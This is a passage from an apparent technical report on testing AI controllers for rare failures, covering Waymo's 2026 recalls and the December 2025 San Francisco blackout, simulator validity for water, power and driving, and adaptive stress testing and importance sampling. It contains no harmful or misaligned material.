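The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority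 to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

A scenario list with only one entry for "freeway construction zone" would group the Phoenix and Bay Area events under the same condition, even though missing a closure sign is a different problem from steering between cones to avoid something else. To find the second problem, testers would have to combine construction with another hazard.

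Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area events on another. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure do not provide independent evidence, and neither do pump controllers in the same heatwave. Five hundred cars safely passing one well-marked construction zone provide much less evidence than one car safely passing 500 different zones.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. In November it recalled 4,488 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix. Engadget's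 *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that one robotaxi also tried to get around a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic.

The new incidents don't show that the June software would fail on the 13 events that led to it. Developers normally add such events to a regression suite, a set of tests based on past failures that every new version must pass. Passing confirms that the software handles those closures, but cones and signs can be laid out in many other ways.

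Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A test set could include tests with the officer visible and tests with the officer hidden and still miss this case, because the danger came from the change between the two. Testing for such cases requires sequences of events, which makes the number of combinations much larger still.

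Known hazards can also remain after a fix. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenario was known but still unsafe.

Neither the flood filing nor the June filing describes what Waymo tested before release. The same failure could result from a missing scenario, an unsuitable pass criterion, an unrealistic simulator or a risk that the company knew about and accepted. The recalls therefore do not prove that Waymo's scenario list was too short, and each possible cause calls for a different remedy.

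### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply and added to the congestion.

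Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that it detected dark signals from about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two per car, although Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the car in the rest.

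Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account is broadly consistent with that. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Each car was still following the rule for requesting confirmation correctly, but the rule no longer suited a fleet and an outage of this size.

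*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 separate reports of trouble with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers had to use a second shared resource, Waymo's telephone line for police and fire crews. They called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The city had reported a similar problem during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes got no effective response.

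Some harm occurred before the surge in requests. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to spend time moving a Waymo car out of the way, so faster remote confirmation at 5 p.m. would not have helped them.

### Why one car at a time is not enough

Tests with a single car don't measure how long a car waits for an answer from a remote assistant when hundreds of cars request one at once. In a single-car test, the assistant has no other requests to handle. The car reaches an unlit traffic signal, requests confirmation, gets an answer in a few seconds and drives on. The developer could repeat this test at every junction in the city, at any hour and in any weather, and the car might pass every time, but the assistant would still be handling only one car.

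Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose cars send 10 requests a minute and the assistants can answer eight. The backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour it is

(10 − 8) × 60 = 120 requests.

With 120 requests waiting and eight answered a minute, the next car has to wait 120 / 8 = 15 minutes. If new requests then fall to six a minute, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog. In this example, the delay is longest at the end of the busy hour, and many cars are still waiting long after requests have fallen to a manageable rate.

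The delay also rises sharply just before the limit. If requests arrive at random and the team answers an average of μ a minute, the simplest queueing model gives an average time from request to answer of

1 / (μ − λ) minutes,

where λ is the average number of requests per minute and has to be less than μ. With a capacity of eight, the average is 15 seconds at four requests a minute, one minute at seven and ten minutes at 7.9. A test at half load would give almost no warning of what happens close to full load.

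The same car can therefore pass in a small fleet and fail in a larger one. Suppose each car in a blackout asks for help once every 50 minutes of driving. A fleet of 300 makes six requests a minute, and the average answer takes 30 seconds. A fleet of 500 starts with ten a minute, but the assistants can handle only eight. The queue would eventually level off at about 100 cars, because waiting cars don't send new requests and the other 400 send eight a minute. One car in five would then be standing still, perhaps at a junction.

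Stopped cars can block other traffic, which leads to more confusing situations and more requests. This calculation leaves out that feedback, so the real limit could be lower than 400 cars.

Since the outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark blackout regions, where cars then request help less often. This reduces the load on remote assistants without the need to hire more. It also means that cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check, so developers should repeat the single-car tests under the new rule. The remedy for the June recall adds to the load, because it includes more remote assistance for cars that enter freeway construction zones. Testing each change alone would miss their combined effect on the total number of requests.

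### Testing many vehicles and linked infrastructures

A blackout test needs to simulate the whole fleet at the largest size the operator plans to run. The simulation has to give the remote assistants, telephone lines and depots their real capacities and let the cars compete for them. Developers can then add cars or reduce staff until the waiting time becomes unacceptable, which shows how much margin they have. Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars at a hearing in March 2026, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* by SFCTA, a county transport agency. Outsiders can't estimate the margin without that ratio.

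The scenario also has to last long enough. A simulation of the San Francisco blackout covering only the three hours from noon would have ended before the surge. Testers should continue past the surge until the queue has cleared and the cars are off the street, because the city received most of its reports after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

An event that disrupts an AI system can also damage its fallback. Waymo had already started returning cars to its depots at about 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which remote assistants need to reach the cars. A scenario that turns off the traffic lights but leaves the depots, telephones and mobile data working is a much easier test than a real blackout.

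Engineers can find such connections by listing what each part of the system needs, such as electricity, data, staff and clear roads, and then cutting off one of these everywhere at once. For the pump controller, they might start with a power cut across the city. The pumps stop first. A few hours later, the batteries at the mobile masts run out and the controller loses its readings from the water tower. Meanwhile, firefighters may be drawing more water than usual. The controller might handle each of these problems alone but fail when they come in this order.

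Demand on other services rises at the same time. On the day of the San Francisco outage, the city's emergency line received 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department had 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual. Testers who assume ordinary demand for everything except the system under test would underestimate both how many emergency vehicles are on the road and how much harm blocking one could do.

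Pass criteria have to cover these wider effects. The delayed ambulance would not show up in an average over all junctions. A fleet test could instead set a maximum waiting time for 99% of requests and a separate limit on how long any car may block an emergency vehicle. It should also measure how quickly the operator answers a call from the fire service.

Cheshomi and colleagues found that published stress tests pay too little attention to links between sectors, changes over time and recovery. One reason may be that linked tests need models and data from several organisations. These tests also multiply the number of scenarios, so testers have to cut the list again. The most reasonable starting point is events in which one cause affects several systems.

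Opinions differ on whether regulators should require such tests. Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" and told the regulator that it raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking. San Francisco replied that blackouts and earthquakes will happen, however the industry describes them. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that the outage highlighted the need to regulate remote assistance.

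San Francisco wants operators to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to update them as the fleets grow. It also wants joint exercises, first as tabletop discussions and then on real roads if a public agency asks for it. An exercise can reveal problems that a simulation leaves out, such as a dispatcher who doesn't know which number to call. But the city says it can't see where Waymo's cars stopped on 20 December or for how long, because the company treats its detailed reports as confidential. Without those records, the city would have to invent much of the scenario for an exercise based on its own blackout.

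## Simulators and how far their results can be trusted

Most tests of rare conditions take place in a simulator, because operators will not cause events such as a burst water main to test new pump software. The result depends on the simulator as well as the AI, so an error in the simulator can make an unsafe controller pass or a safe one fail.

### One simulated test, step by step

Water engineers often use EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to calculate flows and pressures in a pipe network. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, uses EPANET to test a learned pump controller. Such a controller could be tested during a water main burst as follows.

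Developers first set the starting state by loading a file that describes every pipe, pump and tank, then choosing a time and water tower level, such as 6 p.m. on a hot weekday with the tower half full.

Next they apply the disturbance. EPANET's *The Network Model* describes emitters, outlets whose flow depends on pressure, which can represent a leaking pipe. The flow through an emitter is

q = C · p^γ,

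where p is the pressure, C sets the size of the opening and γ is about 0.5 for a nozzle. With C = 16, the break loses about 100 litres a second at a pressure of 40 metres of water (roughly 4 bar) and 50 litres a second at 10 metres.

The AI then acts, and its commands go back into the simulation. Developers should give it only what its real sensors would measure, such as the tower level and a few pressures, and not the location of the burst. WNTR, a software package from the EPA, can pause and restart a run so that a controller can act between steps. It can also simulate pump damage and power cuts.

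EPANET now computes the physical response. It solves for flows and pressures at which the water entering each junction equals the water leaving it, and the pressure lost along each pipe matches the flow through it. Suppose the pumps supply 180 litres a second, customers use 150 and the break takes 80. The tower supplies the remaining 50, or 180 cubic metres an hour. If its floor area is 200 square metres, the water level falls by 0.9 metres an hour. The next step starts from the new level.

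After the last step, developers score the run. They might require at least 1.5 bar at every hydrant outside the street with the burst. They can also run the same burst with the old control rules for comparison, as *Gym4ReaL* does for its own tasks. If every controller fails, the break may be too large for the pumps.

EPANET's default time step is one hour, so testing a controller that acts every five minutes requires a shorter one. Even then, the program calculates a series of steady states, so it can't show the seconds-long pressure surge caused by stopping a pump too abruptly. Testing for that surge requires a different kind of simulator.

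### What changes for a grid or a vehicle

For a power grid, the starting state is the demand, the generator settings and the position of every switch. The disturbance might be a line outage. A power-flow solver calculates the voltages and flows at which the grid would settle afterwards. Even if these are acceptable, the grid can fail before reaching them, for example because a generator disconnects during the first second. Simulating generator speeds requires time steps of milliseconds, and simulating the fast electronics in solar and battery equipment can require steps of microseconds. These short steps slow the calculation, so engineers often run the detailed simulations only for the few cases that look dangerous in the simpler calculation.

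A vehicle simulator also has to produce what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) would record, many times a second. Developers can skip this and give the driving software a list of the objects around the car. This takes much less computation and works for testing the car's decisions, but it can't reveal that the car would have failed to detect a pedestrian.

Replayed sensor data provides realistic images but, like old records from a water network, doesn't respond to new commands. If the recorded car braked and the new software changes lanes instead, the images show the road from the wrong position, and the driver behind still reacts to braking that no longer happens. A useful simulator has to generate new views and make other road users respond to what the software does.

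### Why emergencies are the least reliable part

Engineers calibrate a simulator by adjusting its unknown values until its results match measurements. Most measurements come from normal operation, which can leave large errors hidden. Suppose friction in a water main normally reduces the pressure by 2 metres, and the model has the friction wrong by 20%. The error is 0.4 metres, small enough to be mistaken for gauge error. In a burst, the flow through that main might triple. Pressure loss rises roughly with the flow to the power 1.85, so it reaches about 15 metres. The 20% error is then 3 metres, which could decide whether a hydrant meets its pressure requirement.

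Some assumptions break down altogether. By default, as EPA's *Analyzing a Network* explains, EPANET delivers the full demand at every junction even if the calculated pressure is negative. The notes to version 2.2 of EPANET call this "a physical impossibility". They describe an alternative, pressure-driven analysis, in which the delivered demand is

D = D_full · [(P − P_min) / (P_req − P_min)]^0.5

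for pressures between P_min, below which no water comes out, and P_req, which is enough for the full demand. Take a district that needs 40 litres a second at a pressure of 20 metres or more. At 5 metres it would get half of that, since √(5/20) = 0.5. The default calculation would still deliver all 40.

Simulated customers draw water that the real network couldn't supply, so the tower empties too fast and the pressures come out too low. A controller scored on pressure may therefore fail unfairly, while one scored on the amount of water delivered would get a perfect score even though taps in the real town would run dry.

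*WaterAdmin* (2026), which tests AI agents on a 97-node example network, uses the pressure-driven option because it is more realistic. Developers who use this option also have to enter a realistic value for P_req. With EPANET's default of 0.1 metres or pounds per square inch, the district would still get its full 40 litres a second at almost no pressure. Version 2.2 applies the same P_req to every junction.

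Other defaults can hide a controller's mistakes. EPANET closes the inlet pipes of a full tank, so a controller that leaves a pump running won't make the tank overflow unless the developers allow it. If the program fails to find a solution for one period, it can issue a warning and continue to the next. EPA cautions that errors in tank flows may then affect all later periods. Developers who run many scenarios and save only the scores would miss these warnings.

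Power-flow solvers have a similar problem near voltage collapse, when a grid can no longer carry the power that customers demand. Suppose a city gets its power over two identical lines. If E is the voltage at the sending end, X the combined reactance of the lines and P the city's active power, and the lines have no resistance and the city draws no reactive power, the voltage V at the city satisfies

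V² = [E² + √(E⁴ − 4X²P²)] / 2.

The part under the root can't be negative, so P can be at most E²/(2X). In per-unit terms, let E = 1 and X = 0.5. The limit is then 1.0, and a city drawing 0.8 has a voltage of 0.89. If one line trips, X doubles and the limit falls to 0.5, so the equations have no solution at a demand of 0.8.

The real city would still be in some condition that the solver can't describe. The calculation assumes that customers draw a fixed amount of power, much as EPANET assumes that they draw a fixed amount of water. If the whole load were electric heaters, whose power falls with the square of the voltage, the grid would settle at a voltage of 0.71 and deliver a power of 0.5. Motors behave differently and may stall. The actual response depends on what customers have plugged in, and measurements from ordinary days reveal little about that response because the voltage barely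 changes.

A solver can also fail because of a poor starting guess, so testers should report unsolved cases separately. Dropping these cases may remove the worst emergencies from the test, while counting them all as failures may mean blaming the AI for a solver problem. Testers can often distinguish a real emergency from a solver problem by starting from a solved case with lighter demand and increasing demand in small steps.

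A digital twin that receives live measurements, such as the current water tower level and which switches are open, lets a test start from the system's actual state. However, recalibrating the twin every night on data from another ordinary day doesn't make it simulate a burst main more accurately.

### Checking a simulator against reality

Past incidents provide the most direct check on a simulator. Engineers enter the conditions just before a recorded pipe burst, run the simulation and compare the results with the pressures that the sensors measured. They need to keep some incidents out of the calibration, for the same reason that developers keep test data out of training. Even a close match can be misleading, because two errors, such as a simulated break that is too large and a simulated demand that is too low, can cancel out.

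Engineers can get more data by running matched tests, in which the real system and the simulator start from the same state and receive the same commands. The clearest such measurements in this report come from robotics. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark by researchers at Princeton, NVIDIA and other institutions. The researchers tested seven world models, neural networks that generate what happens next from the current scene and an action. They gave each model the starting state and actions from a real robot run, then compared the video it generated with what the robot had done.

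On one set of runs, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm but 45.4 for the object it was handling. In one case, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, while the generated video showed it lifting the fruit. Errors also grew with time. Cosmos 3's score for visual fidelity from a single camera was 54.0 over the first 30 seconds and 26.6 over complete runs, while the score of the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell from 73.9 to 63.3.

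A high average agreement would have hidden the error that mattered, because the arm follows the commands almost directly but the success of the task depends on the fruit. Similarly, a water simulator would probably match the pressure next to a pump, which the controller sets, better than the pressure at a distant hydrant. If the test is passed or failed at the hydrant, engineers should measure agreement there.

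Correlation is a common summary of such comparisons, but it can be perfect even when the simulator greatly overstates how often controllers pass. Suppose three controllers pass 99%, 98% and 97% of simulated tests and 90%, 80% and 70% of real ones. The correlation is exactly 1, and the simulator is useful for choosing the best controller, but that controller fails 10% of real tests, compared with 1% in simulation.

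Many values in a simulator remain uncertain even after these checks, so engineers also vary them. For the burst, they could repeat the run 1,000 times with different pipe friction, demand and break size, each within a plausible range. If the controller passes every time, the result doesn't depend on knowing those values exactly. If it passes with one friction value and fails with a slightly higher one, engineers should measure the friction. Varying the inputs can't compensate for a mechanism the simulator lacks, though, such as pressure surges in EPANET.

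Finally, engineers can check whether simulated failures recur in reality. They could open a few hydrants at night to imitate a small burst, or repeat a simulated near miss on a closed track with a foam pedestrian. If 14 of 20 simulated failures recur, the other six may be faults in the simulator. This check is especially important for failures found by search algorithms, which can steer a test towards the simulator's mistakes. Engineers should also repeat a sample of the scenarios that passed, because repeating only the failures can't reveal real failures that the simulator missed.

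### Generated scenes and the Waymo World Model

Programmers can't build every strange road scene by hand. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes instead. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce camera images and the three-dimensional points that its cars' lidar would record.

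Engineers can control Waymo's model in three ways. They can change the car's driving, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead when it yielded. They can rearrange the roads, traffic signals and other road users. They can also describe a change in the weather or time of day in words, such as fog, night or snow on a tropical street. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would detect, and a more efficient version runs longer scenes. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

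The argument for broad pre-training is good because a model trained only on a company's own driving records has little to draw on for events its cars never encountered, while general video contains plenty of fires, floods and animals. Waymo also argues that reconstructions of a recorded drive break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, and that its model stays consistent. To test whether the car notices a large unfamiliar animal, a simulator may mostly need to look realistic.

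It is much less clear that the scenes respond correctly to the car. Whether a car can get through a flood depends on the water's depth and speed, which a video rarely shows. The lidar is also a weak point, because ordinary videos contain no lidar data. The model has to infer how a laser would reflect off floodwater, presumably from drives that included very little of it. A condition can therefore be out of distribution for both the simulator and the car.

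Waymo's announcement contains demonstrations but no measurements of how well the simulated scenes match real ones. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo may have such results internally. Its flood recall a few months later doesn't show whether the simulated scenes are accurate, since the cause may have been unrelated to simulation.

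*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for judging this kind of evidence. At level 0, the generated world looks plausible. At level 1, it responds to the car's actions. At level 2, the developers state the conditions and length of time for which the simulator is valid, and the simulator rejects tests outside those limits. Level 3 requires a way to tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving software. Passing a simulated test would count as safety evidence only at level 4, which requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Waymo's public examples demonstrate level 0 and illustrate level 1.

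Oefinger and colleagues tested two openly available driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips. They commanded one of eight manoeuvres for each clip and used a separate network to work out what the generated car had done.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Clips in which the car performed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
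| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. Both models responded to commands, since they matched more than the 12.5% expected from choosing manoeuvres at random. Still, a car at 40 mph covers only about 57 metres in 3.2 seconds, which is too short a distance to test how it drives through a construction zone.

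These figures measure how closely the models followed a command, not how closely they matched a real car. The network that estimated the paths had an average error of 0.77 metres on real video, which is small compared with the differences in the table. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but *WorldLens* (2025), a broader benchmark of driving world models, reports a similar pattern. No model it tested did best at everything, and those that produced convincing textures often violated physics.

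Oefinger and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. Recorded drivers rarely do reckless or unusual things, so the data contain few examples of what happens next. A model may therefore be least reliable when the software under test makes a strange mistake, such as steering between cones. The error could favour the software, since O'Shei attributes the imaginary grasps in the robot benchmark to training on mostly successful runs. Newer models also have trouble with consistency. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift over time in Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3.

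For now, generated scenes are more useful for finding possible failures than for ruling them out. If a car ignores a generated elephant, engineers can look into why and repeat the test with a physical dummy. But they learn little about how a car would handle a real flood from seeing it drive safely through a generated one.

### Real hardware and full-scale test sites

Hardware-in-the-loop tests replace part of the simulation with physical equipment. In the power version, an amplifier reproduces the simulated grid's voltage and applies it to a device such as an inverter, which connects solar panels or batteries to the grid. Sensors measure the inverter's current and send the readings back to the simulation.

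*As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, developed an AI controller that coordinates many inverters to steady the voltage. They tested it in simulation, then with commercial inverters in the laboratory, and finally at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. One of the engineers, Rachid Darbali-Zamora, explained that simulations don't really capture communication problems. With real equipment, the team could check whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed down.

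In the field, the team ran the controller for one whole day and switched it off for another. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. The team said the field data reinforced the laboratory results, but the published account gives no figures for the agreement. Sun, wind and demand can easily differ between two days, so switching the controller on and off at random over several weeks would be a much stronger test. It would still cover only the disturbances that happened in those weeks.

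Real hardware doesn't make the simulated part of the test more accurate. If the model of the surrounding grid is wrong about how customers respond to low voltage, the inverter receives the wrong voltage. These tests also run in real time, so one test bench running day and night completes about 720 one-hour scenarios in a month. If the scenarios are independent and none ends in failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the failure probability.

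Laboratory tests are also limited in size. *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment at the National Laboratory of the Rockies that can imitate a grid for loads of up to 20 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 20 MW. Laboratories can combine their equipment, and slides from ESIG (2026), an association of grid specialists, mention a demonstration in which five laboratories emulated a 500 MW power system. That is still small compared with demand in Texas, which can exceed 80,000 MW.

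Outdoor test grids add real lines, weather and wear. Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses a section of its campus network that it can isolate. T&D World's *Advancing Energy Management with ORNL's Grid Research Innovation and Development Center* explains that fluctuations in voltage and power quality are hard to predict and simulate indoors. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage that utilities use for regional transmission. Engineers there can stress equipment without cutting off any customers.

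Idaho plans to test AI on that grid through its Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) programme. Huffman (2025) writes in *TAIGR* that many vendors at the programme's first workshop acknowledged they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. The programme is voluntary, and its working groups still had to develop the test procedures. The Department of Energy funds a related project, AMARANTH, which addresses the industry's concerns about safety and resilience. Huffman describes the aims and the facilities but gives no test results for any AI system.

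A test site with real power lines could show whether an AI system opens the right switch when a line trips and half its sensors stop reporting. Engineers could repeat the test with different faults, but not for the hundreds of thousands of double outages possible on a large grid. They also can't reproduce a city in a heatwave, where thousands of air conditioners may stall together when the voltage drops. For that, they still need a simulator and the few recordings of real events to check it against.

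## Searching for failures and estimating how likely they are

Running random scenarios in a simulator is a slow way to find rare failures. If a pump controller fails on one evening in a million and the simulator can run 10,000 evenings a night, engineers will wait about 100 nights on average for the first failure. They can shorten the wait by simulating dangerous conditions more often, but how they do this depends on what they want to learn.

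Developers want to find failures so that they can fix the causes. Operators also want to know the probability of failure, so that they can compare it with a target such as one failure in 1,000 years. If a search picks unusually bad evenings, the controller might fail in half the runs, which overstates the real failure rate because few real evenings are that bad. To estimate the real rate, testers need to record how likely each simulated evening would be in real operation.

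### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search in which one program learns to make another fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it for systems that make a series of decisions. At every time step the searching program chooses a disturbance *x*, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a jump in demand. The simulator moves to its next state *s*, and the program receives a reward:

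- log p(x | s) at each step, where p is how likely that disturbance is in that state
- a fixed bonus at the end if the system has failed
- −d at the end if it has not, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

The miss distance measures how close a run came to failure, so it can guide the search before any failure has been found. For a pump controller that fills a water tower, it could be the lowest level the water reached. Without this measure, a run that nearly emptied the tower would score the same as one that left it full.

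Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so once the program can cause failures, it gets a higher reward for causing them in more likely ways. Suppose the tower runs dry if demand exceeds the forecast by a total of eight standard deviations over four hours, and the hourly errors are independent and normal. An error of *z* standard deviations lowers the reward by z²/2. Putting all eight into one hour lowers it by 32, while putting two in each hour lowers it by 4 × 2 = 8. The second path is e²⁴, or about 26 billion, times more likely, so the search would show engineers four hours in a row of fairly high demand instead of one hour of implausibly high demand.

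The search program doesn't need access to the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues tested software whose internal state was hidden, controlling only the random seeds, which are numbers that fix the simulator's random choices at each step. Repeating the same seeds reproduces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment and try different seeds. Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. It favors branches with the highest rewards so far, adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and completes each run with random seeds. It then updates the value of every branch it used.

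### What the search found in aircraft and trucks

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time.

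These shares are not collision rates, since the encounters started from positions likely to cause a conflict and the search then chose unhelpful manoeuvres by the pilots. Many of the failures required flying so aggressive that it almost never happens. In some of the more informative failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so one began its climb from below the other. In the three-aircraft tests, the aircraft coordinated in pairs, and sometimes all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction. The ACAS X team already knew about that flaw and was working on it. The search found the flaw without being directed to it, which is good evidence that it can find real design faults.

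A variant of the method compares two systems by rewarding the search when one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction. They found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with its predecessor, TCAS. After retraining its pump controller, a water company could use this variant to look for evenings that the old version handled but the new one doesn't.

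If the search finds no failures, engineers can't tell whether none were possible or the search missed them. They also can't apply the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, because the search did not sample conditions as often as they occur in use.

Until recently, researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two of them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, with support from its developer, Torc Robotics. In their scenario, the truck and another vehicle come together in one lane while the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The table shows how often each method produced a collision after training. The failure sampler in the last row trains a generative model on error patterns,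 keeps the 30% of patterns that came closest to a collision, and repeats.

| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The commercial planner was much harder to defeat than a simple textbook driving model, which crashed in 40% of runs with random errors. Adaptive stress testing still defeated the planner easily, finding 280 collisions, but it kept finding variations on one pattern, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. The failure sampler found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and much more likely under the assumed errors. That variety may make them more useful to a developer.

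A planner can be in a collision without having made a mistake. Warner and colleagues classed four of the failure sampler's nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can, and attributed the other five to the planner. They also grouped the error patterns from adaptive stress testing into three typical ones. Replaying these caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so developers can use them as a short test for the next version. All the collisions were simulated, and the team has not checked whether they would happen to a real truck.

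### Estimating a small probability

To estimate a probability from deliberately difficult runs, engineers have to correct for the difficulty. Let f(x) be the probability density of the disturbance in real use and g(x) the density from which they draw it in the simulator. The failure probability is

p = ∫ 1[x causes failure] · f(x) dx = ∫ 1[x causes failure] · (f(x)/g(x)) · g(x) dx,

where 1[ ] equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over draws from g, so engineers can draw *n* disturbances from g and calculate

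p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1[xᵢ causes failure] · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

Importance sampling draws simulated disturbances from a distribution g instead of their real-world distribution f, and weights each failure by f/g. The weight is small if the simulator produces that disturbance far more often than it occurs in reality. The average of these weights over all runs, counting runs without a failure as zero, estimates the failure probability. This estimate is correct in expectation for any g that can produce every disturbance that causes failure, but the choice of g determines how many runs are needed to make it accurate.

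Suppose the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails whenever it exceeds 4. Then the probability of failure, p, is about 0.000032. With plain sampling, the typical relative error after *n* runs is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reducing the error to 10% takes about 3.2 million runs, only about 100 of which end in failure.

Drawing instead from a normal distribution centred on 4 makes half the runs fail. The weight is e^(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. The variance of one weighted result, divided by p², is about 4.5. A 10% error therefore requires 4.5/0.1² = 450 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than sampling from the original distribution needs.

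Producing more failures does not always improve the estimate. If engineers centred the distribution on 8, nearly every run would fail, but they would need about 1.1 million runs because most of the true failure probability lies just above 4. The simulator would rarely draw there, and the few draws it made would have enormous weights. Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that a badly chosen distribution can do worse than plain sampling.

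Multilevel splitting takes another route and leaves the disturbances as they are. It breaks the path to failure into stages. If the pump controller fails when the tower is empty, the stages could be 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% full. Engineers start many ordinary runs, keep those in which the level falls to 40%, copy them and continue each copy with new random disturbances. They do the same at every stage, and the failure probability is the product of the shares that get through:

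p = P(reach 40%) × P(reach 30% after 40%) × … × P(reach 0% after 10%).

If a tenth of the runs get through at each of the five stages, the probability of failure, p, is 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about ten million runs to estimate p with a 10% error. Splitting would need about 4,500 at each stage, or 22,500 partial runs, if the copies behaved independently, but they often don't because copies of the same run share its history. The stages also have to lead towards the failure. If a controller can cause a loss of pressure by stopping a pump too abruptly while the tower is full, stages based on the tower level won't lead runs to that failure.

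### Traffic with many vehicles

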